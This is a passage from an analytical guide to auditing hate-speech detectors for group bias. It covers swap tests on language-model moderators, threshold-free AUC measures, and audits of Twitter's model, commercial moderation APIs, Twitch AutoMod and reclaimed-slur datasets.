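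For Black people, the excesses of −0.5 in template 1 and +0.5 in template 2 cancel out. The model still missed a quarter of the hateful sentences about them, so an excess of zero doesn't mean that a group is well protected. The excesses for all the groups always add up to zero, so if a model does very badly on one group, the others will tend to have negative excesses even if it treats them no better than before.

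The next table gives the real results for the hateful templates. Its third column shows how many templates received different labels depending on the group named.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Templates with mixed labels | Excess missed hate against women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
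| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 |

Wang and Song estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on 2,000 random sets of templates drawn from the originals. For women, the 95% interval is 5.4 to 11.2 points for Hy4 and 2.3 to 6.6 for DeepSeek, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. GLM's interval lies just above zero, and MiniMax's includes zero. The only other clear excess of missed hate was 2.9 points, for Hy4 on sentences about immigrants.

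A gap of 8.3 points is large for a model that makes few mistakes. Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, or about 10%, compared with an average of roughly 1.5% for the other groups. Nine of the 32 had unusual spellings, but eight were plain expressions of strong dislike. Higher overall accuracy did not mean a smaller gap. DeepSeek was the most accurate of the four models and had the second-largest gap, while MiniMax was the least accurate and had the smallest.

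Wang and Song see this as the same weakness that Röttger and colleagues found in BERT, and call it structural because it has persisted through such large changes in technology. "Structural" seems too strong, because developers can evidently avoid the problem. Perspective handled sentences about women the same way as those about other groups in the original HateCheck study, and MiniMax nearly does so now. The four models also come from companies based in China, and Wang and Song tested them only in English, so other language models may have different gaps or none.

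HateCheck's sentences and labels have been public for more than five years, so the models may have seen them in training. That could have made them more accurate on HateCheck than they would be on new sentences. It is less likely to have created the gap, because the versions about women were published along with all the others. Memorising the answers would, if anything, have made the gap smaller.

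### "Personal dislike"

The models' explanations suggest why they treated sentences about women differently. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", which it classified as "personal dislike toward a specific individual". When the sentence named trans people instead, its explanation was that the speaker was attacking them for their gender identity. GLM classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as exaggerated frustration with an individual, but the same words about a trans person as an explicit threat.

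Wang and Song used a fixed set of text patterns to look for this contrast in the reasons. They counted a template if the reason for the missed sentence denied that a group was under attack or treated the matter as personal, while the reason for at least one correctly labelled version mentioned a protected group. The contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates they examined for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. MiniMax had only two templates to examine, and neither showed the contrast.

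These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that has labelled a sentence "not hateful" will naturally explain that no group is under attack, whichever group the sentence names. Hy4's mistakes about immigrants show the same contrast in 9 of 15 templates, even though Wang and Song describe many of the reasons Hy4 gave for them as treating hostility as political opinion. The patterns may also favour the result for women. According to the published description, they count dislike "toward a woman" as personal but have no matching pattern for dislike toward a Muslim or an immigrant.

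The stated reasons may not be the real ones either. All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences, about ten times as many shared mistakes as chance would produce. Of these sentences, 24 were abuse, such as "You are human garbage", aimed at an individual or a target that the benchmark doesn't protect, and the models called them hateful. If the models really followed the rule that abuse of an individual isn't hate speech, they should have let these sentences pass. Wang and Song treat the reasons as part of the output and do not claim that they reveal how the models work. The reasons still matter when a moderator reads one before deciding what to do with a post.

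Some of the models' decisions may also be defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to somebody, and a speaker who uses it may have no view about women in general. "That trans person" draws attention to a trait the speaker could have left out, which makes it more likely that the trait is the reason for the threat. If so, the correct label might change with the group, and the test's main assumption would fail. But at least four out of five HateCheck annotators accepted the hateful label for every version that remained in the test. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", and this defence doesn't work there because the sentence is about women in general.

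### Adding a definition

The first prompt did not define hate speech, so it may have been unclear whether attacks on women counted. Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt. That definition covers abuse of people for belonging to a protected group and lists sex among the protected characteristics.

The gap narrowed somewhat but did not close. Women's excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and hardly changed for GLM. Wang and Song conclude that the definition made no difference to the gap, because the intervals for both reductions include zero. But the intervals also include reductions of about four points, so the definition may have helped DeepSeek considerably. The experiment does show that naming sex as a protected characteristic isn't enough. Hy4 still missed 27 statements about women, and in 20 cases its reasons showed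 the same contrast as before.

With the definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model's output gave the reason that immigrants were not on the list. The excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a change too large to attribute to chance. Anyone who writes a definition into a prompt should therefore name every group it is meant to protect, then rerun the swap test to check whether the new wording leaves out a group.

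### Over-flagging on matched sentences

Before Wang and Song matched the sentences, the models also seemed to over-flag some groups much more than others. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On the matched templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points, and most of the other over-flagging gaps disappeared.

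The difference arose largely because HateCheck includes harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs for only some groups. These sentences accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 wrong flags on sentences about Black people. Matching removes them because they have no equivalent for every group. The wrong flags are still just as harmful to the people who use those words, but the group's name alone did not cause most of the 13.

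The evidence that group names cause little over-flagging is weaker than the evidence on missed hate. There are only 96 harmless templates, so one mistake about a group shifts that group's excess by about a point. GLM's remaining 3.6 points could come from three or four sentences, and the interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8. A test this small could easily miss a gap that would matter on a platform with millions of posts. The templates are also short and unambiguous, so they are weak evidence about harmless posts that are difficult to judge.

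A swap test of any size would miss some over-flagging. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 HateCheck sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it, even though its explanations often described the words as a quotation. These mistakes were spread evenly across the groups, so swapping the names would not reveal them.

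## Comparing error rates on real posts, in research models and deployed services

Comparing error rates on real posts can reveal mistakes that a swap test misses. The auditor picks a term, such as "Muslim", from a lexicon and collects posts containing that term. People who haven't seen the detector's output label each post as hateful or harmless. The auditor then compares the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates on these posts with its rates on posts without the term.

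The posts should be a random sample of those containing the term. If the auditor searches for hostile posts instead, the harmless ones found will often come from heated arguments, and the detector may wrongly flag them more often than ordinary harmless posts.

### Measures that don't depend on a threshold

Error rates also depend on the threshold, and a platform may choose a different one from the auditor's. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed measures that do not depend on a threshold. They worked at Jigsaw, which developed Perspective API.

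Three of their measures use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If someone picks one harmless post and one hateful post at random, AUC is the probability that the hateful one gets the higher score. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds of post perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a set of harmless posts $N$ and a set of hateful posts $P$,

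$$\text{AUC}(N,P)=\frac{\text{number of pairs in which the hateful post scores higher}}{|N|\times|P|}$$

with ties counting as half. Let $N_g$ and $P_g$ be the harmless and hateful posts that name the group, and $N_b$ and $P_b$ those in the background. The three measures are

$$\text{Subgroup AUC}=\text{AUC}(N_g,P_g)$$
$$\text{BPSN AUC}=\text{AUC}(N_g,P_b)$$
$$\text{BNSP AUC}=\text{AUC}(N_b,P_g)$$

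BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means hateful. A low BPSN AUC means harmless posts naming the group often score higher than hateful posts that don't name it, which leads to over-flagging. A low BNSP AUC means hateful posts naming the group often score lower than harmless posts that don't name it, which leads to missed hate speech. A low subgroup AUC means the detector does poorly at separating hateful from harmless posts about the group.

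Here is an invented example with eight posts.

| Posts | Scores if harmless | Scores if hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the group | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Background | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.9 |

Both hateful posts naming the group score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1.0. An auditor who looked only at posts about the group would find nothing wrong. BPSN AUC compares the harmless posts about the group, which score 0.3 and 0.6, with the hateful background posts, which score 0.5 and 0.9. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, but the harmless post at 0.6 scores higher than the hateful one at 0.5, so BPSN AUC is 0.75. BNSP AUC is 1.0.

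A platform using this detector has no good threshold. A threshold of 0.45 would catch every hateful post, but it would also flag half of the harmless posts that name the group, and none of the other harmless posts. Raising it to 0.65 would avoid flagging any harmless posts but miss the hateful post that scored 0.5.

A detector can also raise a group's scores without ranking any harmless post above a hateful one. Borkan and colleagues measure this with the average equality gap, which is the probability that a harmless post naming the group outscores a harmless background post, minus one half. In the example, this happens in three of four pairs, so the gap is 0.25. A detector that treated the two sets alike would have a gap of zero. Auditors can calculate the same gap for hateful posts. A gap may do no harm by itself, since a good threshold may still exist.

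### Why pinned AUC misleads

To calculate pinned AUC, an older measure, the auditor builds a test set with half its posts from the group and half drawn at random from the whole dataset, then computes a single AUC. Dixon and colleagues introduced the measure with their templates, and the same team later described its faults. The score changes with the share of a group's posts that are hateful, and good results on one kind of bias can hide another kind.

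Writing the measure out shows why. Suppose that a share $p$ of the group's posts and a share $q$ of the others are hateful, and ignore the few posts about the group that end up in the random half. Then pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, and BPSN AUC gets the weight

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{(p+q)(2-p-q)}$$

In the example, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5, so BPSN AUC has a weight of one quarter. The other three AUCs are 1.0, which gives a pinned AUC of 0.94. That looks good, even though a quarter of the pairs that matter for over-flagging are in the wrong order. If 90% of the group's posts were hateful and the detector treated each kind of post as before, pinned AUC would rise to 0.99. If only 10% were hateful, it would fall to 0.87. An auditor comparing these figures would see a difference between groups that comes entirely from the share of hateful posts in the test data.

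### Two versions of Perspective API

Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples to reduce bias. On template sentences containing "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43, meaning it usually scored a harmless sentence with that word above a toxic sentence without it. The sixth version raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91. For "gay", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84, but the average equality gap on harmless sentences barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. Jigsaw had not removed the penalty for the word, but had reduced it enough that a harmless sentence with "gay" usually scored below a toxic sentence without it.

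The team also released 1.8 million comments from online forums, all labeled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, paid raters also recorded which groups the text mentioned. Raters can identify comments that word matching would miss, such as those about "same-sex marriage" that contain no term for gay people. Raters judged 28% of the comments about gay and lesbian people toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so pinned AUC would have been a poor choice for this dataset.

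The real comments revealed more bias than the templates, mostly through over-flagging. The bias was worst for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people. In comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its harmless examples, the sixth version did better for most groups. It did no better for Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

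### Twitter's audit of its own abuse model

Jigsaw's remedy required knowing in advance which words lead to errors. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) looked for those words by examining a model's mistakes. Working at Twitter, they studied a model that scored English tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning content that stays within the company's rules but may still harm people. Twitter did not recommend tweets that scored above a threshold to people who didn't follow the author. It also used the scores to rank replies and to ask users to reconsider a harmful tweet before posting it. The model never removed tweets, but a wrong flag could reduce the number of people who read an author's tweets.

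The team started with tweets that human annotators had already labelled, five per tweet. They applied Twitter's threshold and separated the tweets that the model had wrongly flagged from the others. Then they trained a simple linear classifier to predict, from a tweet's words, whether the model had wrongly flagged it. They ignored very common and very rare words, which left 6,313, and examined the 350 with the highest weights.

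Sorting these words by hand produced a much wider list than most auditors would think of:

- identity terms that Jigsaw's tests already covered, such as "gay", "muslim" and "trans", and others that they didn't, such as "islam", "girl" and "religion"
- slurs that some members of the groups concerned have reclaimed
- "racist" and "privileged", which people often use to criticise prejudice
- countries and regions, such as "palestine" and "ethiopia"
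- politicians, parties and political labels
- sexual words, and swear words that aren't meant as insults, as in "I saw his ass at the store yesterday"

A high weight suggests that the model may have treated a word unfairly, but doesn't prove it. The classifier compared wrong flags with all other tweets, including the many that the model had correctly left unflagged. A swear word that is common in both rightly and wrongly flagged tweets could therefore get a high weight.

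Yee and colleagues ranked the harm by calculating BPSN AUC for each keyword on newer tweets, where a lower value means worse over-flagging. The gap between the best and worst keywords was 0.317, compared with 0.162 for subgroup AUC and 0.110 for BNSP AUC, so the model's performance varied most across keywords on the measure of over-flagging.

Some of the rankings rest on very few tweets. The test data had 6,843 tweets containing "men" but only 165 containing "lesbian" and 79 containing "privileged". BPSN AUC makes fairly good use of small samples, because the hateful posts come from the background and only the harmless ones have to contain the keyword, but there were just 55 harmless tweets containing "privileged". The team found that results for rarer keywords varied more and recommended deliberately collecting test tweets that contain them.

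The way Twitter collected its training data may explain some of the over-flagging. Twitter chose about a quarter of the tweets because an existing model had scored them highly or users were likely to report them, and annotators judged 30% of these abusive. The rest were a random sample weighted by views, of which annotators judged only 2% abusive. Yee and colleagues argue that this mix had too few harmless tweets containing the keywords.

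The researchers therefore added about 46,000 random tweets containing the keywords, which made the training set 9% larger. For each keyword, they added half as many tweets as there were harmless ones already in the set. They left out political and sexual terms. After retraining, the range in BPSN AUC fell from 0.317 to 0.264, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

The change in range overstates the improvement because the range depends only on the best and worst keywords. A measure of variation across all the keywords barely moved, from 0.063 to 0.062. BPSN AUC rose for some keywords and fell for others. The team found no sign that the amount of new data, the share of abusive tweets or the size of the test set explained the difference. When they grouped the keywords by theme, scores improved for gender terms but not for insulting words for women. They judged the new model better than the old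 one but called the gains in fairness minimal.

The same basic idea had worked better for Dixon and colleagues, but they measured its effect on templates. Real tweets contain many other words that can raise a score, and adding harmless examples of one word may not help much with the others.

### Five commercial services

Companies that buy moderation services usually can't retrain the model, and they know much less about it than Twitter's staff knew about theirs. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five such services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. They ran the error-rate and swap tests in the spring and again in the summer, with consistent results.

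The team used four English datasets. Civil Comments, from the Jigsaw collection described above, has longer texts, while HateXplain has short ones that are often openly abusive. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied hate. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs, along with harmless sentences about the same groups. The table gives the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate.

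| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

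OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is almost certainly wrong. Half of the ToxiGen sentences are hateful, so OpenAI's published accuracy of 70.3% and false-positive rate of 5.6% imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones. Its published F1 score is also consistent with 54%. At that rate, OpenAI missed slightly more than Amazon and considerably more than Google.

Error rates depended as much on the dataset as on the service. Perspective wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain but only 1% in ToxiGen, where it missed three quarters of the hateful posts. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective, which overstate its performance on most of the datasets Hartmann and colleagues tested. They found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three.

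Thresholds caused some of the errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but labelled only 62% of the sentences correctly, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate. Only Jigsaw gave customers real guidance on choosing a threshold.

### Differences between groups

Hartmann and colleagues sorted the ToxiGen texts by which of eight groups they were about and compared the services using pinned AUC. They balanced the hateful and harmless texts about each group, so differences in how much hate each group receives shouldn't distort the results. But with balanced data, BPSN AUC still makes up only a quarter of pinned AUC, so a moderate tendency to over-flag could be hard to see.

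| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Black | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Disabled | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Female | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Jewish | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Latino | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
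| Muslim | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Google's service did no better than guessing on sentences about disabled, Jewish and Muslim people. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, of which 200 were hateful and 200 harmless. A platform that deleted everything the service flagged would have removed nearly all the harmless sentences along with the antisemitic ones. The service's highest false-positive rate for any one group was 99%.

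Hartmann and colleagues found that the services over-flagged texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. The services more often missed hate against disabled people, and also against Asian and Latino people, especially in the case of Microsoft's service. They were generally most accurate on texts about women. Some of these comparisons are based on small samples. For example, the ToxiGen test had only 202 sentences about women.

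### The swap test on the same services

The team then ran a swap test with 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a word for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group. They made 25,738 sentence pairs by inserting these terms into Dixon and colleagues' templates, and another 9,190 by replacing terms in HateXplain posts.

They subtracted the hate score for the marginalised group's version of a sentence from the score for the dominant group's version. A negative result therefore means the service gave the marginalised group's version a higher hate score. The alternative text for the published chart wrongly states the opposite.

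Most marginalised groups had negative results, though many were small. LGBTQIA+ terms did worst, with negative results from every service. The average was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. The larger gap is enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold, and an auditor who tested only the abbreviation would have missed most of the problem. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

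The gaps were mostly larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A sentence that already scores 0.95 because of an insult has little room to rise when the group changes. The test couldn't support any conclusion about disabled people, because the templates had no terms for them and HateXplain supplied only 31 sentence pairs.

### Which words appeared in the errors

In the last part of the audit, Hartmann and colleagues analyzed the services' mistakes on HateXplain and ToxiGen using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output. The analysis took more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft. The researchers grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "women", and averaged their contributions.

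Identity terms contributed heavily to the wrong flags. For Google, they made up 26 of the 50 groups of words that contributed most. Every service except Perspective wrongly flagged a sentence reporting a Pew survey's finding that Jews face more discrimination than any other religious group in the United States. In Amazon's case, the words "Jews" and "discriminated" raised the score. In hateful sentences that the services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the score.

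Two of the researchers also read a random 5% of the errors, 928 wrong flags and 1,086 missed cases, and coded the likely reason for each. The table shows four of the categories for wrong flags.

| Likely reason for the wrong flag | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence with an identity term | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of prejudice or other facts | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
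| Harmless use of a slur | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |

A group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence explains only about one in six wrong flags overall, so making these services ignore identity terms would probably leave most of the wrong flags in place. Many of the other mistakes involved sentences that mention prejudice to report or oppose it, and a detector has to understand the whole sentence to get those right.

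The coding isn't independent evidence for the SHAP results, because the researchers looked at the SHAP scores while categorizing the errors. They attributed an error to the identity term if it was the only word SHAP highlighted in a neutral sentence. They also applied SHAP only to errors. An identity term may raise the score just as much in posts the service labels correctly, so the analysis can't show how often such a term leads to an error.

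The researchers' coding showed problems with the datasets' labels. They judged that between 2% and 13% of the posts counted as each service's wrong flags were in fact hateful, and that between 7% and 12% of the posts counted as missed hate were harmless. They couldn't decide on another 9% to 18% of cases. Small differences in error rates between groups could easily come from the labels.

### Why the tests disagree about Google and Amazon

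Google's service had very poor error rates on texts about Muslims. On HateXplain, its pinned AUC for these texts was 0.42, worse than guessing. Yet the swap test found no large penalty for Muslim terms. Hartmann and colleagues found these results hard to reconcile, but suggest that the service may have reacted to related words, such as "Islam", which the swap left in place.

Another explanation is that the service reacted to religion in general. It returns scores for topics, including "religion and belief", "finance", "politics" and "firearms and weapons", as well as for insults and toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score. If they included the topic categories, a harmless sentence about Muslims could get a high score for being about religion. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would hardly change the score, because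 the sentence would still be about religion.

The SHAP results fit this explanation well, since the words that contributed most to Google's wrong flags included "Christians", "Mormon", "Hindu", "tax" and "weapon", which all match topics on its list. If this is right, part of the 99% false-positive rate comes from treating a topic label as a hate label. Rerunning the test with only the categories for toxic, insulting and derogatory text would show whether it is. Customers could make the same mistake, particularly as Google tells them not to depend on the scores.

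The swap test also used different sentences. In HateXplain, 97% of the posts used for the Muslim swaps were hateful, leaving about 120 harmless ones. The templates added several hundred more harmless sentences, but these average five words and can't reproduce the news reports and arguments where a name appears alongside words like "jihad".

Amazon's results conflict in the opposite direction. In the swap test, it had the largest penalty of any service for Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless sentences. But it flagged only 7% of all harmless ToxiGen sentences, and its pinned AUCs for the two groups were 0.89 and 0.91 on Civil Comments. Most likely, the names raised scores, but usually not enough to reach the threshold. A customer who set a lower threshold might see many more harmless posts about Muslims and Jews flagged.

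Error rates can also differ between groups when the detector treats them alike, if the texts about one group are harder to classify. In this way, the reclaimed slurs in HateCheck exaggerated some of the gaps that Wang and Song first measured.

### From test sets to platforms

Half of the texts in most of these tests were hateful, a far higher share than on any large platform. On Civil Comments, Amazon's error rates imply that about 92% of its flags were correct. If only 3% of posts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, 27% of its flags would be correct, with between two and three harmless posts flagged for every hateful one.

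*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested detectors on real tweets in several languages and found the same problem. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were offensive without attacking a protected group. Lowering the threshold for flagging added more errors. The study concludes that full automation would either remove a lot of harmless speech or leave up much of the hate. The detectors worked better for ranking posts for human moderators to check. A simulation suggested that the number of moderators companies report is enough to meaningfully reduce exposure to hate in English, French and German, while posts in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese are effectively unmoderated.

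A small difference in false-positive rates between groups can affect many people. If a platform has a million harmless posts about Muslims and a million about Christians, a gap of two percentage points means 20,000 more wrong flags for one group than for the other.

### Twitch's AutoMod

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool that lets streamers on the video streaming site Twitch filter their viewers' chat. The researchers created private streams on Twitch. One automated account posted comments from four datasets, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices about those it had blocked. The researchers sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, and had to create 30 developer accounts because Twitch kept banning the accounts.

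At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. It caught 41% of those in a dataset people wrote to fool detectors, but only 6% and 7% in the two collections of implied hate. It also blocked 16% of the harmless messages. With only the relevant filter switched on, it caught 19% of the messages attacking women, 12% of those about race, ethnicity or religion, and 11% of those attacking disabled people.

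Slurs seem to explain most of the difference between what AutoMod caught and what it missed. The researchers took 110 hateful messages without slurs that AutoMod had let through, and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

The team also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, for example to educate people or support a group. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These results show that the tool wasn't applying Twitch's rule, which allows such words when the speaker's good intentions are clear. The percentages don't describe ordinary chat, since the researchers picked phrases likely to cause trouble.

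AutoMod's failures differ from those of the commercial services. Google's service flagged too much text about certain groups, whether or not it contained an insult, while AutoMod missed most attacks that didn't contain a slur. An auditor who tested AutoMod only with identity terms might have concluded that it was fairly harmless.

### Language models as moderators

Shukla and colleagues gave several language models Twitch's guidelines and the same messages, and the models did better than AutoMod. But measures based on AUC are harder to apply to such models, because the models return a label instead of a score. An auditor can also ask for a confidence figure and rank the posts by it, but how well this works depends on the model. Wang and Song calculated the probability that a correct answer had a higher confidence figure than a mistaken one. It was 0.93 for GLM-5.3-Flash but only 0.78 for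 MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models were also about equally confident in their mistakes about different groups, so sending uncertain cases to a human wouldn't close the gap in missed hate against women. When a model's confidence figures are unreliable, it is safer to compare false-positive and false-negative rates directly.

Some newer detectors let the customer define hate. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, take a written policy along with the text to be judged. An audit of such a model applies only to the policy the auditor used, because a platform that words its policy differently could get different errors for the same group.

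### Auditing a service that changes or closes

Audits of commercial services go out of date quickly. OpenAI now offers its moderation service under a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", and can change the model behind it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how such changes affected research that relied on Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers they could return to. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

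A change like that can look like a reduction in bias. If a company retrains its model so that all scores fall, false-positive rates at a fixed threshold will drop for every group, and the gaps between groups may shrink. BPSN AUC depends on the order of scores, so it would improve only if the model became better at ranking harmless posts about the group below hateful ones. An auditor should report BPSN AUC alongside the error rates, with the date of the test.

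Perspective API is in its last month and open only to existing users, because Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February. Jigsaw isn't helping customers move to a replacement. It also hasn't published enough about its annotators and training data for outsiders to work out why the model over-flags some groups.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* comes with an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After Perspective closes, auditors can still use these scores to calculate error rates and BPSN AUC for datasets that label both hate and the group mentioned. Swap tests and attribution methods need scores for altered sentences, so auditors can run them on Perspective only until the end of December 2026.

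## Reclaimed slurs and the judgement of the groups concerned

To score a detector, an auditor needs to know which texts are hateful. Whether a text containing a slur is hateful can depend on who wrote it, for whom and why. In these invented posts, [slur] stands for any word that some of its targets have reclaimed.

| Use | Post | Written by a member of the group | Written by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
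| Reclaimed | "Dinner with my favourite [slur]s tonight" | Harmless | Probably hateful |
| Quotation | "He called me a [slur] and drove off" | Harmless | Usually harmless |
| Counter-speech | "Stop calling people [slur]s" | Harmless | Usually harmless |
| Abuse | "Nobody wants you here, you stupid [slur]" | Disputed | Hateful |

If a lexicon records only that the word is a slur, an auditor who relies on it has to count all four posts as hateful, and a detector that flags all four gets a perfect score.

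Quotation and counter-speech are usually clear from the wording. Reclaimed use is harder to recognise because someone outside the group can write the same sentence. A post can also combine these uses, as the Instagram post in the Oversight Board's Arabic case did by discussing slurs in order to reclaim them.

The audience matters because reclaiming a slur doesn't always make it acceptable for everyone to use. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, a group presents the word as an acceptable name for itself, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the word for camaraderie but still treat it as an unacceptable name for the group, as with the n-word.

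Members of a group can also use a slur against each other with real contempt. HateCheck's definition of hate speech makes no exception for group members, but other definitions largely exempt them, so an auditor has to choose a definition before labelling such posts.

### One text, two possible authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested how much it matters who wrote a post. They selected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles that used slurs in apparently harmless ways but that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", then filled the blanks with eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people to create the QueerReclaimLex dataset.

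Six trans or non-binary annotators judged the texts, two to each text. They decided whether each text would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if a group member wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. A detector given only the text gives the same answer for both authors, so it must be wrong about one of them for roughly two thirds of these texts.

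The instructions explain part of the gap. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, applied only to outsiders. A member's post counted as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The figure for outsiders is more informative because the researchers had picked tweets that seemed harmless, yet the annotators thought most of them would do harm if an outsider had written them.

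The two annotators gave the same answer for 83% of texts when the author was a member of the group and 69.5% when the author was an outsider. The published kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, are 0.80 and 0.60. With three possible answers (harmful, harmless or uncertain), 83% agreement can't produce an ordinary kappa as high as 0.80, so the researchers may have given partial credit for smaller disagreements. They also dropped 88 cases in which one annotator chose "harmful" and the other "harmless", so the models weren't tested on some of the hardest cases.

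They then tested Perspective API, Detoxify and three language models. Each language model judged the texts first with no information about the author, then with a sentence stating whether the author was a member of the group, and finally with that sentence and four worked examples. The table gives F1 scores for finding harmful texts. The last row gives the score for a detector that flags every text, calculated from the shares of harmful texts.

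| Model | Member: author not stated | Member: stated | Member: stated, with examples | Outsider: author not stated | Outsider: stated | Outsider: stated, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Flag everything | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

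When GPT-3.5 wasn't told the author's identity, it did barely better on texts by group members than if it had flagged everything. The published results imply that it wrongly flagged about four in five of the harmless texts. Telling the models that the author was a member helped GPT-3.5 a little and the other two hardly at all. The paper's conclusion mentions an average fall in F1 of 19.8% even when the models were told the author was a member, but the results table shows no such fall.

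The worked examples made more difference. With them, Llama 2 wrongly flagged roughly 20% of members' harmless texts, down from roughly 70%, but it also missed more of the harmful ones. Mistral got worse. All three models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from the same information.

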